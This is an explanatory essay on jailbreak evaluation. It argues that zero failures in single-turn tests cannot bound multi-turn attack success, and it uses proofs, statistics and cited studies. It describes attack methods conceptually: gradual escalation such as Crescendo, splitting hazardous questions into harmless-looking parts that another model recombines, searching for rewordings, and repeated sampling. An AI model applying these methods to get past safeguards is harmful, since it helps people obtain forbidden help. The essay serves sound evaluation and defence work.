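# What a clean single-turn jailbreak test says about multi-turn attacks

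## What a clean single-turn result reports

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give the forbidden help anyway. Developers and outside testers measure how often jailbreaks work, commonly by sending each attack as one message in a new conversation and counting the successes. When the count is zero or close to it, people tend to call the model robust. "Robust" can mean several different things, and the test supports some of those claims much better than others.

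A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The conversation history is the earlier messages and replies that the model receives when it answers. A single-turn test has no history, because each attack is one message that starts a new conversation. A multi-turn attack may use several turns, and the attacker may adapt to the replies.

Suppose a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a new detective novel and instructs it never to reveal the murderer. When a reader asks directly who did it, the chatbot refuses. Another reader asks who the suspects are, then where each was on the night of the death, then which alibis hold up later in the book. The chatbot answers because these are common questions about detective novels, and after three turns only the doctor is left. The reader asks whether the doctor did it, and the chatbot confirms it. A tester could ask the direct question in a hundred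 different wordings, each in a new conversation, and get a hundred refusals without discovering that a series of ordinary questions reveals the murderer.

A judge, sometimes a person but more often another model, reads each reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. In the publisher's test, it is 0 out of 100.

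### How a single-turn test runs

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems, has two benchmarks that illustrate the procedure. The first, AILuminate, uses a prompt set, which is a large collection of written requests in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The tester sends the model each request in a separate conversation, a judge labels the reply as violating or non-violating, and the share of violating replies determines a grade. The second, the Jailbreak Benchmark, adds a pass in which a generator disguises the same requests with known techniques such as role-play and misdirection. MLCommons submits each disguised version to the same model and labels the replies in the same way. The resilience gap is the drop from the first score to the second.

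Conley and Chang (2026) used a simpler version in *Proprietary Problems*, their study of fifteen commercial models for the network company Cisco. They gave each model 2,006 adversarial prompts and graded its single reply to each as a pass or a fail. Their single-turn ASR is the number of successful prompts divided by 2,006, so each success adds about 0.05 percentage points.

The grading scale in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* offers one standard for a clean result. Its top grade, Excellent, requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies be violating, which would allow two violating replies on a prompt set the size of Cisco's. When MLCommons ran version 0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark on 39 systems, none earned Excellent even on the undisguised requests, and under attack none did better than Good, two grades lower.

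Single-message tests are appealing because every model can face the same messages. If the attacker can react to replies, two models that answer the first message differently will receive different second messages, and it is hard to tell whether a gap between their scores comes from the models or from the attacker's choices. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) leaves out multi-turn attacks for much this reason. It calls them "an important real-world threat", but their dependence on the state of a conversation and on an adaptive attacker makes them difficult to label and to repeat under controlled conditions. MLCommons (2026), in its announcement of that work, recommends "controlled, single-turn, stateless evaluation", where stateless means that nothing carries over from one prompt to the next.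 Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, has people write the attacks for its leaderboard and uses only single-turn ones "for the sake of evaluation simplicity", although the same people have experience with longer attacks.

Several well-known benchmarks still tested only single turns in 2026. MLCommons limits AILuminate to one human prompt and one machine response. The same limit applies to version 0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark, a draft release that MLCommons planned to follow with version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. The method that Maple and colleagues propose for its successor is also single-turn. Conley and Chang classify two academic benchmarks, HarmBench and TrustLLM, as single-turn.

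The same list of harmful goals can be used in single-turn or multi-turn tests, though. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and pursued each over several turns, so a score "on HarmBench" may come from either kind of test. Some newer public trackers use both kinds, as the AI security company Gray Swan does when its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The tracker's headline figure is the chance of a break within one attempt, which was 1.4% on the chemical test for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026. Because these tests include multi-turn attacks, a low figure is more direct evidence about conversations than a low single-turn figure.

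An ASR of zero can also result from a judge that misses harmful replies or a model that refuses too much. MLCommons describes the error rates of its version 0.5 judge as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and Maple and colleagues warn that a judge's average accuracy can hide blind spots for particular kinds of attack. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type.

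### When the attacker can answer back

In 2024, researchers published gradual-escalation attacks such as Crescendo, which begin with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden request one step at a time. Developers then tested most defences on single messages.

Zhang and colleagues give a notation for such attacks. Call the model M and the attacker's goal x. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ and the model returns a reply rₜ. The history before turn t is the list of everything exchanged so far, Hₜ₋₁ = (q₁, r₁), …, (qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), and the reply is

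rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message with the same history may fail once and succeed the next time. That is why it makes sense to speak of an attack's success probability.

In a single-turn test, t is always 1 and the history is empty. In a conversation, the model's reply depends on Hₜ₋₁ as well as the new message, and the attacker can choose qₜ after reading r₁ to rₜ₋₁. A multi-turn attack is therefore best thought of as a strategy for choosing each message based on the replies so far, whereas a single-turn attack is a piece of text. Some attackers write all their messages in advance, but the model still answers the last one with its own earlier replies in context, and those replies may include half of what the attacker wanted.

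The attacker in this setting sees only the text of the replies and has no access to the model's internal workings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its safety filters. The attack budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and queries that the test allows. A retry means rewording the current message after a refusal, and a restart means going back to the first turn or another earlier one. The number of turns alone is a poor measure of the budget. An attacker with five turns per conversation, three tries at each turn and ten conversations can send the model up to 150 messages, although the transcript of the successful attack will show at most five. Zhang and colleagues found that some published attacks lost much of their advantage over others once all had the same budget. When attackers get several attempts, testers often report ASR@k, the share of harmful goals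 reached at least once in k separate attempts.

Longer conversations also need a scoring rule. Any-turn scoring counts a conversation as a success if any reply in it is harmful, while final-turn scoring counts it only if the last reply is harmful. Suppose the publisher's chatbot names the doctor at turn four, then refuses at turn five when the reader asks it to repeat the name. The conversation is a success under the any-turn rule and a failure under the final-turn rule, even though the reader knows who did it. For the same set of conversations, the any-turn success rate is always at least as high as the final-turn rate. The two rates are equal when the attacker stops at the first success.

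Both rules can miss an answer that is spread over several replies. If the chatbot had only cleared the other suspects one by one, no single reply would have given the murderer away, and a judge who read each reply separately would have found nothing wrong. The framework of Zhang and colleagues allows for this case, since its judge may score either the latest reply or the whole history against the goal x.

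### Five quantities behind the word "robust"

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, point out that jailbreak success depends on the threat model (what the attacker can see and do), the attempt budget, the judge and the defences in place, and that organisations differ in their protocols. So "the model is robust" can be a statement about any of at least five quantities, even after everyone has agreed on a judge:

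- p̂, the observed rate: successes divided by attempts in the test that somebody actually ran.
- p, the population rate: the average success probability over the whole population of prompts from which the tester drew the sample, with each prompt sent once in a fresh conversation.
- W₁, worst-case single-turn success: the success probability of the best single message in a stated set of messages, whether or not anyone has found it.
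- Wₘ, worst-case multi-turn success: the success probability of the best strategy in a stated set of strategies that keep within an attack budget B. Where the budget matters, the symbol is Wₘ(B).
- f, the deployed failure rate: the share of real conversations, over all users, in which the model gives forbidden help.

A clean single-turn result is a report that p̂ is 0 or close to it. Everything else has to be inferred.

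Estimating p from p̂ is ordinary statistics, provided that the test prompts are a fair sample of some population of attacks. The tester partly chooses that population. Maple and colleagues sort single-turn attacks into four families: rewording the request, encoding it, openly telling the model to drop its rules or play a character who has none, and arranging the parts of a message so that the harmful part passes. They warn that informal collections lean towards the most publicised styles. The mix of attacks can greatly change p. Suppose a model resists every role-play attack but gives way to one encoded request in ten. If the population is nine-tenths role-play and one-tenth encoded requests, p is 1%. If the split is even, p is 5%. A change in the mix can therefore make a model appear to improve from one year's test to the next when the model hasn't changed.

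The deployed failure rate, f, differs from p in which users it counts and what system they use. Most users never attack the model. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and a tenth of the attacks succeed, attacks add one failure per 100,000 conversations to f, and a company could truthfully quote that figure about a model that any patient attacker can break. Ordinary users may also run into failures that no prompt set contains. The deployed system also often includes more than the model. Conley and Chang say that their results describe base models and do not carry over to products with system prompts, content filters or custom software around them. Artificial Analysis ran open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without safety classifiers because a motivated attacker could do the same.

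W₁ is a maximum and p is an average, so p can be tiny even when W₁ is 1. If one prompt in a million always works and the rest never do, p is one in a million, and a test of 2,006 prompts drawn at random has about a 0.2% chance of including the one that works. An attacker doesn't have to draw at random. Maple and colleagues describe attackers who use automated, repeated queries to search for fragments of text that they can attach to many different requests. After one person has done that search, everybody else can copy the result.

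A single message is a strategy that stops after the first turn, so Wₘ is at least as large as W₁ as long as the set of strategies includes all the single messages. A successful single-turn attack therefore also counts as a successful attack in the multi-turn setting. But a clean single-turn result doesn't show that multi-turn attacks will fail, because W₁ can be 0 while Wₘ is 1. In that extreme case, the publisher's chatbot could refuse every reader who sends one message and give the doctor's name to every reader who sends four. Measured averages can also differ widely. Conley and Chang recorded 2.74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on single messages and 24.68% on multi-turn attacks.

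## Why single-turn success cannot cap multi-turn success

Under a few conditions, the inequality between W₁ and Wₘ follows from logic and holds for every model. It sets a lower bound on worst-case multi-turn success, but no amount of single-turn testing can set an upper bound.

### The inclusion argument

Let S₁ be the set of strategies that send one message in a new conversation and stop. Let Sₘ be the set of strategies that send at most m messages. Write P(s) for the probability that strategy s succeeds in the eyes of the judge. Worst-case success is then the largest such probability in each set:

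W₁ = max P(s) over all s in S₁

Wₘ = max P(s) over all s in Sₘ

Any strategy in S₁ sends one message, which is no more than m, so it also belongs to Sₘ. Its success probability is the same in both settings because the system receives the same first message with the same empty history, and has no information about whether another message will follow. Sₘ therefore contains every strategy in S₁, usually along with many others, and adding strategies to a set can't lower its maximum success probability. Hence W₁ ≤ Wₘ. The same reasoning gives W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W₃ and so on, for as many turns as the attacker has.

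Researchers who build multi-turn attacks often assume this. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues describe multi-turn jailbreaks as the real threat to chatbots and single-turn attacks as "merely a special case". In *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition that also makes single-turn attacks a special case. An attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at some turn t ≤ N, where N is the attacker's turn limit. With N = 1, this defines a successful single-turn attack.

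When choosing which methods to survey, though, Li and colleagues counted an attack as multi-turn only if it involved at least two queries or coordinated several conversations. This definition excludes single-message attacks, but the inequality still holds if success at any turn counts. The attacker can send the winning message first and then a second message, such as "thank you", which makes it a two-turn attack.

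If a single message works 30% of the time, worst-case multi-turn success is at least 30%, and showing this doesn't require a multi-turn test. Likewise, if no strategy of up to m turns works more than 1% of the time, no single message does either. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, can thus give what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an "existence proof": one success is enough to show that a weakness exists. After a clean single-turn test, people usually want to infer a low Wₘ from a low W₁, but that inference is invalid.

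### A chatbot that passes every single-turn test

A chatbot could refuse whenever the conversation history is empty and otherwise do whatever the user asks. Every single-message attack on it would fail (W₁ = 0), but every attacker who sent a second message would succeed (W₂ = 1).

If a tester sent the same million messages, each in a new conversation, to this chatbot and to one that refuses everything, the two sets of transcripts would be identical. No statistic computed from those transcripts could distinguish the chatbots, however large the sample and however good the judge, even though one is perfectly robust in multi-turn conversation and the other has no robustness there.

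Perhaps a looser cap could survive, such as "multi-turn success is at most ten times single-turn success". It can't. Pick any two probabilities a and b, with a below 1 and b at least as large as a. Build a chatbot that complies with any first message with probability a, and with any later message with probability

c = (b − a) / (1 − a)

An attacker with two turns fails only if both messages fail, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − c) = 1 − b. So this chatbot has W₁ = a and W₂ = b. For example, with a = 0.01 and c of about 0.9, attacks succeed 1% of the time on single messages and 90% of the time over two turns. Every pair of values with W₁ ≤ W₂ is possible for some chatbot, so W₁ puts no upper limit on W₂ below 1.

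Longer tests can also miss failures that occur after their last turn. For example, a chatbot that refuses five times and complies from the sixth turn onwards would pass any five-turn test.

Real models' replies depend on the conversation history, which single-turn tests never vary. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) makes this point about single-turn attack methods in general, which are good at finding weaknesses in how a model handles a prompt but "not designed to analyze safety behavior as a function of interaction history". Even a single exchange can noticeably change how a model behaves. In *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, attack success rates were higher in two-turn conversations than with single prompts, and the increase was largest for Google's Gemma-3.

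Applications that answer each message without any memory of earlier ones are an exception, which helps show that the gap comes from conversation history. Each message to such an application is in effect a first message, so if no single message can draw out a harmful reply, no series of messages can either. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, accordingly recommends single-turn attacks for testing applications without memory, and warns that systems which rely on conversation history may be vulnerable to attacks that appear only after several turns.

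Designers of safety benchmarks have warned against reading too much into a good score. According to *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which introduced a set of 100 prompts, a result of 0% unsafe replies means only that the test found no risks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) says its benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can reveal a lack of safety but can't establish safety. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

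These warnings are mostly about incomplete search, where a better prompt may exist that the tester didn't try. Trying more prompts helps with that problem, but not with the toy chatbot, where the tester could try every possible prompt and still learn nothing about the second turn. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on MLCommons' later benchmark, lists this other gap, the absence of sustained interactions, among its limitations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 were explicit about blind spots of this general sort. They give the exclusion of multi-turn manipulation as an example of what a jailbreak benchmark ought to declare.

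### Conditions for the inequality

The proof relied on a single-message attack being equally likely to succeed whether or not the attacker could have sent more messages. If that probability differs between the two settings, the inequality can fail.

The most obvious way to get a W₁ higher than Wₘ is to measure them on different systems. A tester might send single messages to a bare model but hold conversations with the finished product, which has filters around the same model. W₁ for the bare model may well exceed Wₘ for the product. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which applies only when both numbers come from one system with the same safeguards and settings.

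The judge has to be the same too, and using the same judge model may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes distort a measured rate. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates nonetheless average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge leans towards "harmful" with the first and towards "harmless" with the second. A judge could easily lean one way when it reads a single reply and the other way when it reads a long transcript.

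The attacker must also be free to stop. Suppose the toy chatbot is reversed, so that it grants every first message and refuses every later one. Every single-turn attack now succeeds, so W₁ = 1. If a tester runs conversations of exactly two turns and applies final-turn scoring, every conversation ends in a refusal and the measured success rate is 0, even though the chatbot granted the attacker's request at turn one. Any-turn scoring fixes this, as does letting the attacker stop after a success.

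Published tests score multi-turn conversations in different ways. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for running safety tests, labels each conversation by its most compliant turn, so a later refusal can't erase an earlier success. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores multi-turn runs by how often they end in a refusal. Of the eight models tested, four refused more often in the multi-turn runs and four refused more often in the single-turn test. The paper doesn't present this as a controlled comparison, and under that scoring rule neither result would contradict the inclusion argument.

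A monitor that covers the whole conversation does not break the inequality in the worst case, even though it can detect a pattern across ten messages that no single message reveals. Li and colleagues separate the monitor, which is the safety mechanism that a deployed system can apply, from the judge, which only measures success. The monitor is part of the system under attack. When the attacker's first message arrives, the monitor has the same information it would have in a single-turn test, so it blocks the message with the same probability. If the reply gets through, the attacker has it, and closing the conversation afterwards cannot take it back.

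Whole-conversation defences can bring Wₘ down towards W₁. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check the conversation for signs of manipulation before each reply. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attack methods fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. But if some single message still works on the defended model half the time, the worst-case multi-turn success rate against that model is still at least a half.

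### Why measured rates sometimes reverse

Testers do sometimes record lower success rates for multi-turn attacks than for single-turn ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using fifty difficult multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and allowing each attack twelve calls to the target model per question. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three single-turn methods obtained the right answer 27.3%, 35.3% and 46.7% of the time, while Crescendo, the multi-turn method, obtained it 20.7% of the time.

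This result doesn't refute the inequality, which compares the best attack in each set rather than measured rates. Crescendo is only one member of the multi-turn set, and an attacker who can hold a conversation can also use the single-turn method that scored 46.7%. These figures suggest that worst-case multi-turn success on the fifty questions was at least about 47%, and that Crescendo was a poor choice against this model.

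Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a measured success rate, which is an estimate, from its estimand, the quantity the test is supposed to estimate. Two rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable. They discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second had one. A request with only a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. A single-turn test that allows hundreds of tries can therefore easily produce a higher success rate than a multi-turn test that allows one conversation, and the difference would not show which kind of attack is stronger.

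A conversation can also work against the attacker, because earlier refusals stay in the history. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attacks succeeded in 54.7% of five-turn conversations overall. The model refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and attacks succeeded in 6.64% of those. The paper attributes the drop to the refusal staying in the model's context. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since the requests a model refuses at once are probably also the ones it would resist longest. An attacker with restarts can abandon the conversation and open a new one, so a test without restarts measures a weaker attacker.

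A higher limit on turns can even coincide with a lower measured rate. *SAGE* (2025) ran automated conversations with limits of five, six and seven turns, and the overall rate of harmful outcomes rose from 5.7% to 6.7% and then 7.9%. For Meta's Llama-2 models, however, it fell from 3.7% at six turns to 3.5% at seven, while their refusal rate rose from 49.2% to 58.8%. Worst-case success can't fall when the limit rises, because the attacker can ignore the extra turn. But *SAGE* used a fresh set of conversations for each limit and an attacker that didn't try to find the best strategy, so the rate it measured could fall.

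Reversals also occur when researchers compress a conversation into one message. *M2S* (2025) reports that some multi-turn jailbreaks became more successful when rewritten this way. Such results show that strong single-turn attacks exist, which raises the lower bound on Wₘ but does not set an upper bound.

### Harm assembled from harmless replies

So far, we have counted an attack as successful only if a particular reply was harmful. But a conversation can do harm even when no reply is harmful on its own, which makes the case that single-turn success caps multi-turn success even weaker.

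The publisher's chatbot does so if it clears the innocent suspects one by one. To see how much each reply gives away, suppose the novel has eight suspects and the reader at first thinks each is equally likely to be guilty.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out a theory of such cases. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a specific forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to know something forbidden and is happy to work it out from permitted outputs. If p is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and p′ the confidence afterwards, their measure of leakage is

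p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures the proportional increase in the adversary's confidence. It is multiplied by p′ because the proportional increase alone can be misleading. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the adversary with a usable answer.

The probability that the novel's reader assigns to the culprit rises from 1/8 to 1, a leakage of log₂ 8, or three bits. This information leaks in seven steps, one for each innocent suspect cleared. Clearing the first, which leaves seven suspects, leaks log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits. Clearing the last, when only two suspects remain, leaks one bit. A filter that blocked any reply leaking more than one bit would therefore let the whole conversation through.

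This also means that applications without memory are not an exception. The chatbot doesn't have to remember anything, because the person reading its answers is keeping notes. The seven questions could be asked in seven separate conversations, or from seven accounts, and even a judge who read each conversation in full would find nothing wrong.

Brown and colleagues tested this on real models. When they asked GPT-5 their biology questions directly, it gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, mostly because it refused. They then had a weaker model without safety training break each question into innocent-looking parts, put the parts to GPT-5, and combine the replies. The score rose to 45.3%, and to 50.6% when they trained the weaker model for the task. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the weaker model can guess at a multiple-choice question, whereas a refusal scores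 nothing. But GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, so it did give substantial help. Brown and colleagues also describe people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities, asking for cover letters and answers to interview questions as honest applicants routinely do.

Better single replies can't fully solve this. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits the total leakage must also reduce usefulness to honest users. In the novel's case, the publisher could protect the secret from patient readers only by having the chatbot sometimes decline to discuss alibis, which are much of what readers of detective novels want to discuss.

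The problem can also arise without an attacker. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for conversations where risk emerges gradually from subtle or changing cues, including conversations with people in distress. A test of one message at a time would miss much of the risk those updates are meant to address.

### A missing guarantee and the evidence that remains

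The inclusion argument shows that a clean single-turn result does not logically limit multi-turn success. The result can still be evidence about conversations, even though it guarantees nothing, because nearly everything people know about complicated systems comes from inductive evidence.

The argument even implies that a clean result should count for something. Suppose that a fraction r of models are robust in conversation. All of these are robust to single messages too, so with a reliable judge all of them pass the single-turn test. Let v be the share of the remaining models, the ones that conversations can break, that pass it as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which has passed is robust in conversation is

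r / (r + (1 − r) × v)

Since v is at most 1, this is never lower than r. How much higher it is depends on v. When r is 20%, a pass on the single-turn test raises the probability of robustness to 71% if a tenth of the breakable models pass, to 33% if half do, and to 22% if nine in ten do.

No argument about sets of strategies can determine v, because it depends on the models that companies actually build and can change as they build them differently. There is some reason to expect v to be high. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, attributes the shift towards conversation to models having become much better at refusing harmful requests in a single direct prompt. If developers train specifically against single messages, passing a single-message test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in other conditions. Similarly, an internal OpenAI model built to work alone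 for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

In a small sample in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), four models with no single-turn failures failed in 5.0% to 75.7% of multi-turn conversations, depending on the model. This suggests that a clean single-turn result can sometimes be a poor guide to the multi-turn failure rate.

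## What zero failures bound in numbers

A clean single-turn test puts an upper bound on p, the average success rate of single messages from the population the tester sampled, but not on what happens in a conversation. Testing more prompts tightens the bound on p. For an attacker with more than one attempt, the bound on the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts.

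### The limit from one clean test

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random, sends each one once in a new conversation and sees no successful attack. Each prompt had a probability of 1 − p of failing, so the probability of a clean sheet was (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10% and n were 100, that probability would be about 0.003%, which makes a clean sheet strong evidence against so high a p. The usual convention is to reject every p that would produce a clean sheet less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

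p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model has zero failures in n prompts, the 95% one-sided upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 100, which some models have passed without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95%. For n = 2,006, the size of Cisco's prompt set, it is 0.15%.

The 95% means that a tester who uses this rule in many tests will set the limit too low in at most 5% of them. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 2.95% for this particular model, because that chance also depends on how robust the model seemed before the test.

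The same calculation extends to tests with some failures, where statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. With zero failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 prompts, so two accurate reports of the same zero-failure test can give different limits.

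Zero failures on 2,006 prompts would be enough for MLCommons' top grade, but would not establish with 95% confidence that p is below the 0.1% that grade requires. That would take 2,995 prompts without a failure. The upper limit on p is higher still if the judge misses some harmful replies. If it detects only 80% of successful attacks, zero recorded failures on 100 prompts limits 0.8 × p to 2.95%, and so p to 3.7%.

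### Prompts that nobody drew at random

The derivation needs the prompts to be independent random draws from one population. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which applies the Clopper–Pearson limit to filters that screen for attacks, formally assumes that the malicious test examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution of malicious inputs.

The 3/n limit assumes that the prompts are a random sample, which is rarely true of benchmarks. People write or select benchmark prompts to cover a list of hazards, and there may be no larger collection that they were randomly drawn from. One can still read the limit as applying to the prompts that the same team would have produced by the same process. Attackers don't use that process, though, so the limit doesn't cover the prompts they write.

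Benchmarks also tend to contain families of related prompts. Suppose 100 prompts consist of ten harmful requests, each in ten wordings. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the tester has made only ten observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 2.95%. The right limit is usually somewhere between the two, because wording does matter. When *ShallowDefend* (2026) pools safety rates across five test suites, it accounts for such families with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of dialogues about the same behaviour. This doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because every resample also has no failures. A cautious tester can instead set n to the number of distinct requests.

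Doing this properly requires defining the population first. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) paired each of a set of base requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts, defined the population as all of these pairs, and drew 300 at random for each task before any were examined. The resulting confidence intervals are valid for that population. Anyone interested in a different set of attacks has to define that set and draw a new sample from it.

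### More attempts

An attacker who fails once can open a new conversation and send another message. If the attacker makes k such attempts, each with a fresh random prompt from the same population, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

This increases with p, so an upper limit on p gives an upper limit on the whole expression. After a clean test on n prompts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

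| Clean test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 2.95% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2,006 prompts | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

When the attacker has as many attempts as the tester had prompts, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success is always 95%. After 100 prompts with no failures, the largest per-message success rate p that the test could not reject is the one at which 100 messages would all fail 5% of the time. At that p, the attacker's next 100 messages have a 95% chance of including a success. A clean test therefore puts almost no limit on the chance of success for an attacker with many times as many attempts as the test had prompts.

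Real attackers often retry the same prompt, and prompts differ. Some may work on one try in three and others never. Let prompt i succeed with probability xᵢ on each try, so that p is the average of the xᵢ. With k independent tries at each prompt, the share of prompts that succeed at least once is on average

the mean of 1 − (1 − xᵢ)^k

For k above 1, the function 1 − (1 − x)^k is concave. Its curve flattens as x grows because extra tries add little when a prompt already works often. The average of a concave function is never higher than the function at the average (Jensen's inequality), so this mean is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if every prompt works 1% of the time, ten tries raise the success rate to 9.6%. If one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is also 1%, but ten tries leave it at 1%. Differences between prompts can therefore lower the success rate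 over k tries but never raise it above this bound, so the limits in the table also hold for retries.

These bounds assume that the attacker can't tell which prompts are weak. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who finds such a wording can keep using it, and their prompts are then no longer a random sample.

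Repeated sampling alone can also greatly raise the chance of getting a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 harmful requests, using a single turn and no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

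The formula covers an attacker who opens ten conversations and sends one random message in each, but not one who sends ten messages in a single conversation. In the single conversation, the model answers the second message with a history that the test never included, and the attacker has chosen that message after reading the first reply. The message's probability of success may therefore be unrelated to p. For the toy chatbot that refuses only first messages, the formula gives 0 for any k, even though the chatbot doesn't refuse the second message.

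### From attempts to turns

The probability of a failure somewhere in a conversation can still be broken down by turn. Fix an attack, and let uₜ be the probability that reply t is harmful, given that none of the earlier replies was. The conversation gets through m turns safely with probability

(1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂) × … × (1 − uₘ)

This is exact, with no assumption that turns are independent, because each uₜ already takes account of the histories that the attack produces. The probability of at least one harmful reply is therefore at most

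u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ

Mathematicians call this a union bound. If no uₜ is above 1%, a ten-turn attack succeeds at most 10% of the time.

A single-turn test provides evidence about u₁ at most. A gradual-escalation attack opens with an innocent question, so u₁ is near zero on almost any model. The other terms in the sum depend on conversation histories that the tester never created.

The later terms can be far from the first. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) put 500 scripted medical conversations to each of eight models. In each one, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to self-treat and asks for help with medication, then asks two follow-up questions fixed in advance. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies. Where the first reply was safe, 53.7% of second replies were unsafe, so using u₁ in place of u₂ would have been wrong by a factor of two. Three independent attempts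 at 26.4% would produce at least one unsafe reply 60% of the time, but the actual share over three turns was 71.6%. The follow-ups ask for different things from the opening message, so the conversation history may not explain the whole increase.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests over much longer conversations, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. In four of the six pairings of model and request, every first reply was safe. Across those four pairings, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 39% to 57% at the sixth reply and from 56% to 78% at the fifty-first. Each pairing had only 20 first replies, so the clean results put an upper limit of 14% on the first-turn rate. The later rates are not estimates of uₜ, because the conversations continued after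 an unsafe reply and the rates include conversations in which the model had already given one. They do show that a model's chance of giving an unsafe reply can change during a conversation, so a rate measured at the first turn can't be assumed to hold at later turns.

*Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* (Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem on what one would have to know to infer multi-turn safety from training on single harmful requests. The paper measures a conversation's risk by adding up the probability of an unsafe reply at each turn, given the history actually reached. It proves that, without further assumptions, performance on the training requests puts no useful limit on this sum. Two models can have identical training losses while one fails at every turn and the other at none.

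With further assumptions, they obtain

risk ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

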